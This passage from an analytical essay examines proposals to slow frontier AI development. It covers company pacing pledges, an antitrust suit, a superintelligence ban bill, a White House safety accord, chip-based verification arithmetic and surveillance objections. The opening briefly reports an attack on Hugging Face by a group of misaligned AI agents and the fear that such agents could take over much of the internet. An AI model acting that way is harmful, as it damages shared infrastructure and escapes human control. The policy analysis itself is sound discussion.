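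He gave two reasons for changing course. AI was speeding up the development of AI, and had been since roughly the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its promises. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in a similar way.
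2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

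In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that companies are racing recklessly but not that they should set the pace. He writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position can benefit the leader, so Anthropic would give up less than it appears to, though its proposal would still slow the race.

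Support for slowing AI led to action only gradually. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and at the end of that month it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wants the time for security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could get longer. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a legal limit of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

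A fixed 14-day wait slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If a new generation takes four months, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. If AI cuts the work to two weeks, the wait doubles the cycle. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however quickly the machines worked, which would rule out the infinite growth in Ord's equations. The weakness of such a rule is that a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

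These steps are evidence against the view that no company will ever accept a disadvantage, but they are small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They say the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), their evidence is mostly the executives' public replies to Amodei on September 12, plus a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories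 acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing in private to slow down. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

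Public statements of agreement may not be enough to prove a conspiracy. But the suit exposes a real obstacle, because a company that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage, and coordinating a slowdown with its competitors may violate antitrust law. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their talks. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

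Congress wrote the antitrust laws and can make exceptions to them. It can also order a slowdown itself, in which case the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Part of the pressure that executives describe as inevitable therefore comes from rules that legislators could change.

### A bill, an accord and two appeals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built, and the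 United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Their ban would cover a system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly apply this definition to products already on sale.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for prohibition on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

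President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies accepted four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent auditor and a committee of the board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

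On December 3 officials and the companies agreed that each company would have its internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls would be due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also set for January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) says a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

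The accord does not slow AI development, even if everyone keeps to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help enforce a later limit, because auditors who know how a company trains its models would help a government verify a pause.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser still. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026).

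In one week in September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). On November 23, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year"). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get the framework written.

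Requests to stop have failed, and the promises that companies have kept are small. But no government has passed a law or signed a treaty that limits training, so these events can't show whether either would work. The lack of a ban after less than four years of asking is also poor evidence about the future. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments did not sign a chemical weapons treaty that provided for inspections until 1993.

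### Chips, factories and power lines

A halt would be enforceable if inspectors could find the machines that train advanced AI. Very few companies can make those machines, which gives inspectors a good starting point.

- Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest.
- TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan.
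- Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need.
- ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each costs around $200 million or more, and the company sells about 50 a year.

A government that controlled the output of these companies could limit the supply of new chips, though not the use of chips that customers already own. For those, inspectors would have to look for large sites, and a short calculation shows how large. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10²⁶ training operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. In 90 days one chip does

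10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations,

so a run of 10²⁶ needs about 32,000 chips. They would cost roughly $1 billion to buy and draw about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A group with 1,000 chips would need eight years.

The leading companies build far larger campuses, designed to draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI tracks these using satellite images and building permits. A 45-megawatt site is harder to spot from above because many ordinary factories use that much power.

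In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a full log of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches to check whether the logged training produced the saved records. Somebody would also have to track every new chip from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret stock.

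Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company registers 500,000 chips for answering customers' questions and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 70 chips at random, the chance that they find none of the 32,000 is (1 − 0.064)⁷⁰, or about 1%. Sampling works only if nobody can fake the saved records, and a hostile government could eventually break the security on today's chips. Inspectors could also use power meters, customs records, evaluators inside the companies and rewards for whistleblowers.

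Unregistered chips are a more serious problem. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is a small part of the world's supply, so export controls may work well enough to keep a rival behind. But it is more than four times the 32,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI counted computing power equal to at least 15 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and 32,000 is about 0.2% of that.

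Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has also proposed a way to enforce limits without inspectors. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. States would not have to trust each other or sign a treaty, but each would have to judge correctly how close its rivals were to superintelligence, and a wrong guess could start a war.

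### Cheaper training and downloadable models

Training frontier AI models is expensive. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford found that training costs were rising 2.4-fold a year and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. But the cost of matching the previous year's frontier models falls quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

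Two trends lower the cost of a given AI capability. Epoch AI found that better methods cut the computing it needs about threefold a year, and chips give roughly 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these trends make the capability about 4.5 times cheaper each year. A halt would probably slow both, because researchers could run fewer large experiments and chip makers would have fewer customers. The last column below uses an illustrative figure for a halt, with the cost falling only 1.8-fold a year.

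| Years after a halt begins | Cost if progress continues as before | Cost if the halt slows progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $49 million | $309 million |
| 4 | $2.4 million | $95 million |
| 6 | $120,000 | $29 million |

The bottom row is a rough estimate because trends in AI have rarely been steady for six years, but the general pattern matters more than the exact figures. A limit on billion-dollar training runs would work for a few years. After that, inspectors would have to lower the limit and search for smaller sites, or governments would also have to restrict research into better methods.

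Anyone can copy and modify a model once its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are available to download, and no government can recall it. Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models were about a year behind the leading closed models in 2024 and about three months behind in 2025, though it changed its method between the two estimates. With a three-month lag, a government that waited six months after seeing a dangerous capability in a closed model might find that a downloadable model already had it.

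A training limit could still be useful despite the short lag. Developers of open models also need large numbers of chips, so inspectors could find them too. Some of these developers catch up partly by training on the leading models' answers, so they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. But a halt would have to come before the release of whatever people wanted to prevent, and include the companies, mostly Chinese, that make the best open models.

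### Washington and Beijing

Trump has cited rivalry with China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he canceled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the draft, and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a voluntary version in June. Amodei also rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

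The United States and China have begun to cooperate a little. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. It could correct a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds. Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt that inspectors could verify, so it is too early to say that either would refuse one. If both governments come to fear superintelligence more than they want it, they will be in something like an assurance game, where an offer could change what each expects of the other.

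American leverage may also shrink. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. The same month, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made working chips. If China can eventually produce advanced chips on its own, a halt will depend on its consent and its willingness to admit inspectors, as it already does at its chemical plants.

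### "An exhaustive surveillance state"

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks used to favor narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so he now wanted "a more blunt intervention". His pause would exempt specialized systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Laboratories could still sell access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them safer.

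Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Kurzweil had made much the same objection to Joy's proposal for broad relinquishment. Governments could also use a computer-monitoring system to watch people, and they would be tempted to keep it after the danger had passed.

A halt requires more monitoring if it has to detect smaller training runs. A limit at 10²⁶ operations would concern sites with tens of thousands of chips, which belong to large companies and governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations without monitoring private communications. Hendrycks's exemptions would make inspections harder, because chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train models, and inspectors would have to distinguish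 between these uses. They would still be inspecting companies and would have little reason to monitor private citizens.

Hodak's objection gets stronger over time. "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt, contains a draft treaty with much tighter limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fit in one cabinet, and universities and small companies own many such cabinets. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training cheaper.

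A delay or a conditional pause of a few years would require surveillance comparable to how governments already monitor nuclear material and banks. A permanent prohibition would eventually require governments to monitor small groups of computers and some kinds of research, unless scientists found that superintelligence will always need enormous machines. Hendrycks's pause has no end date, so whether Hodak is right about it depends mostly on how long it lasts.
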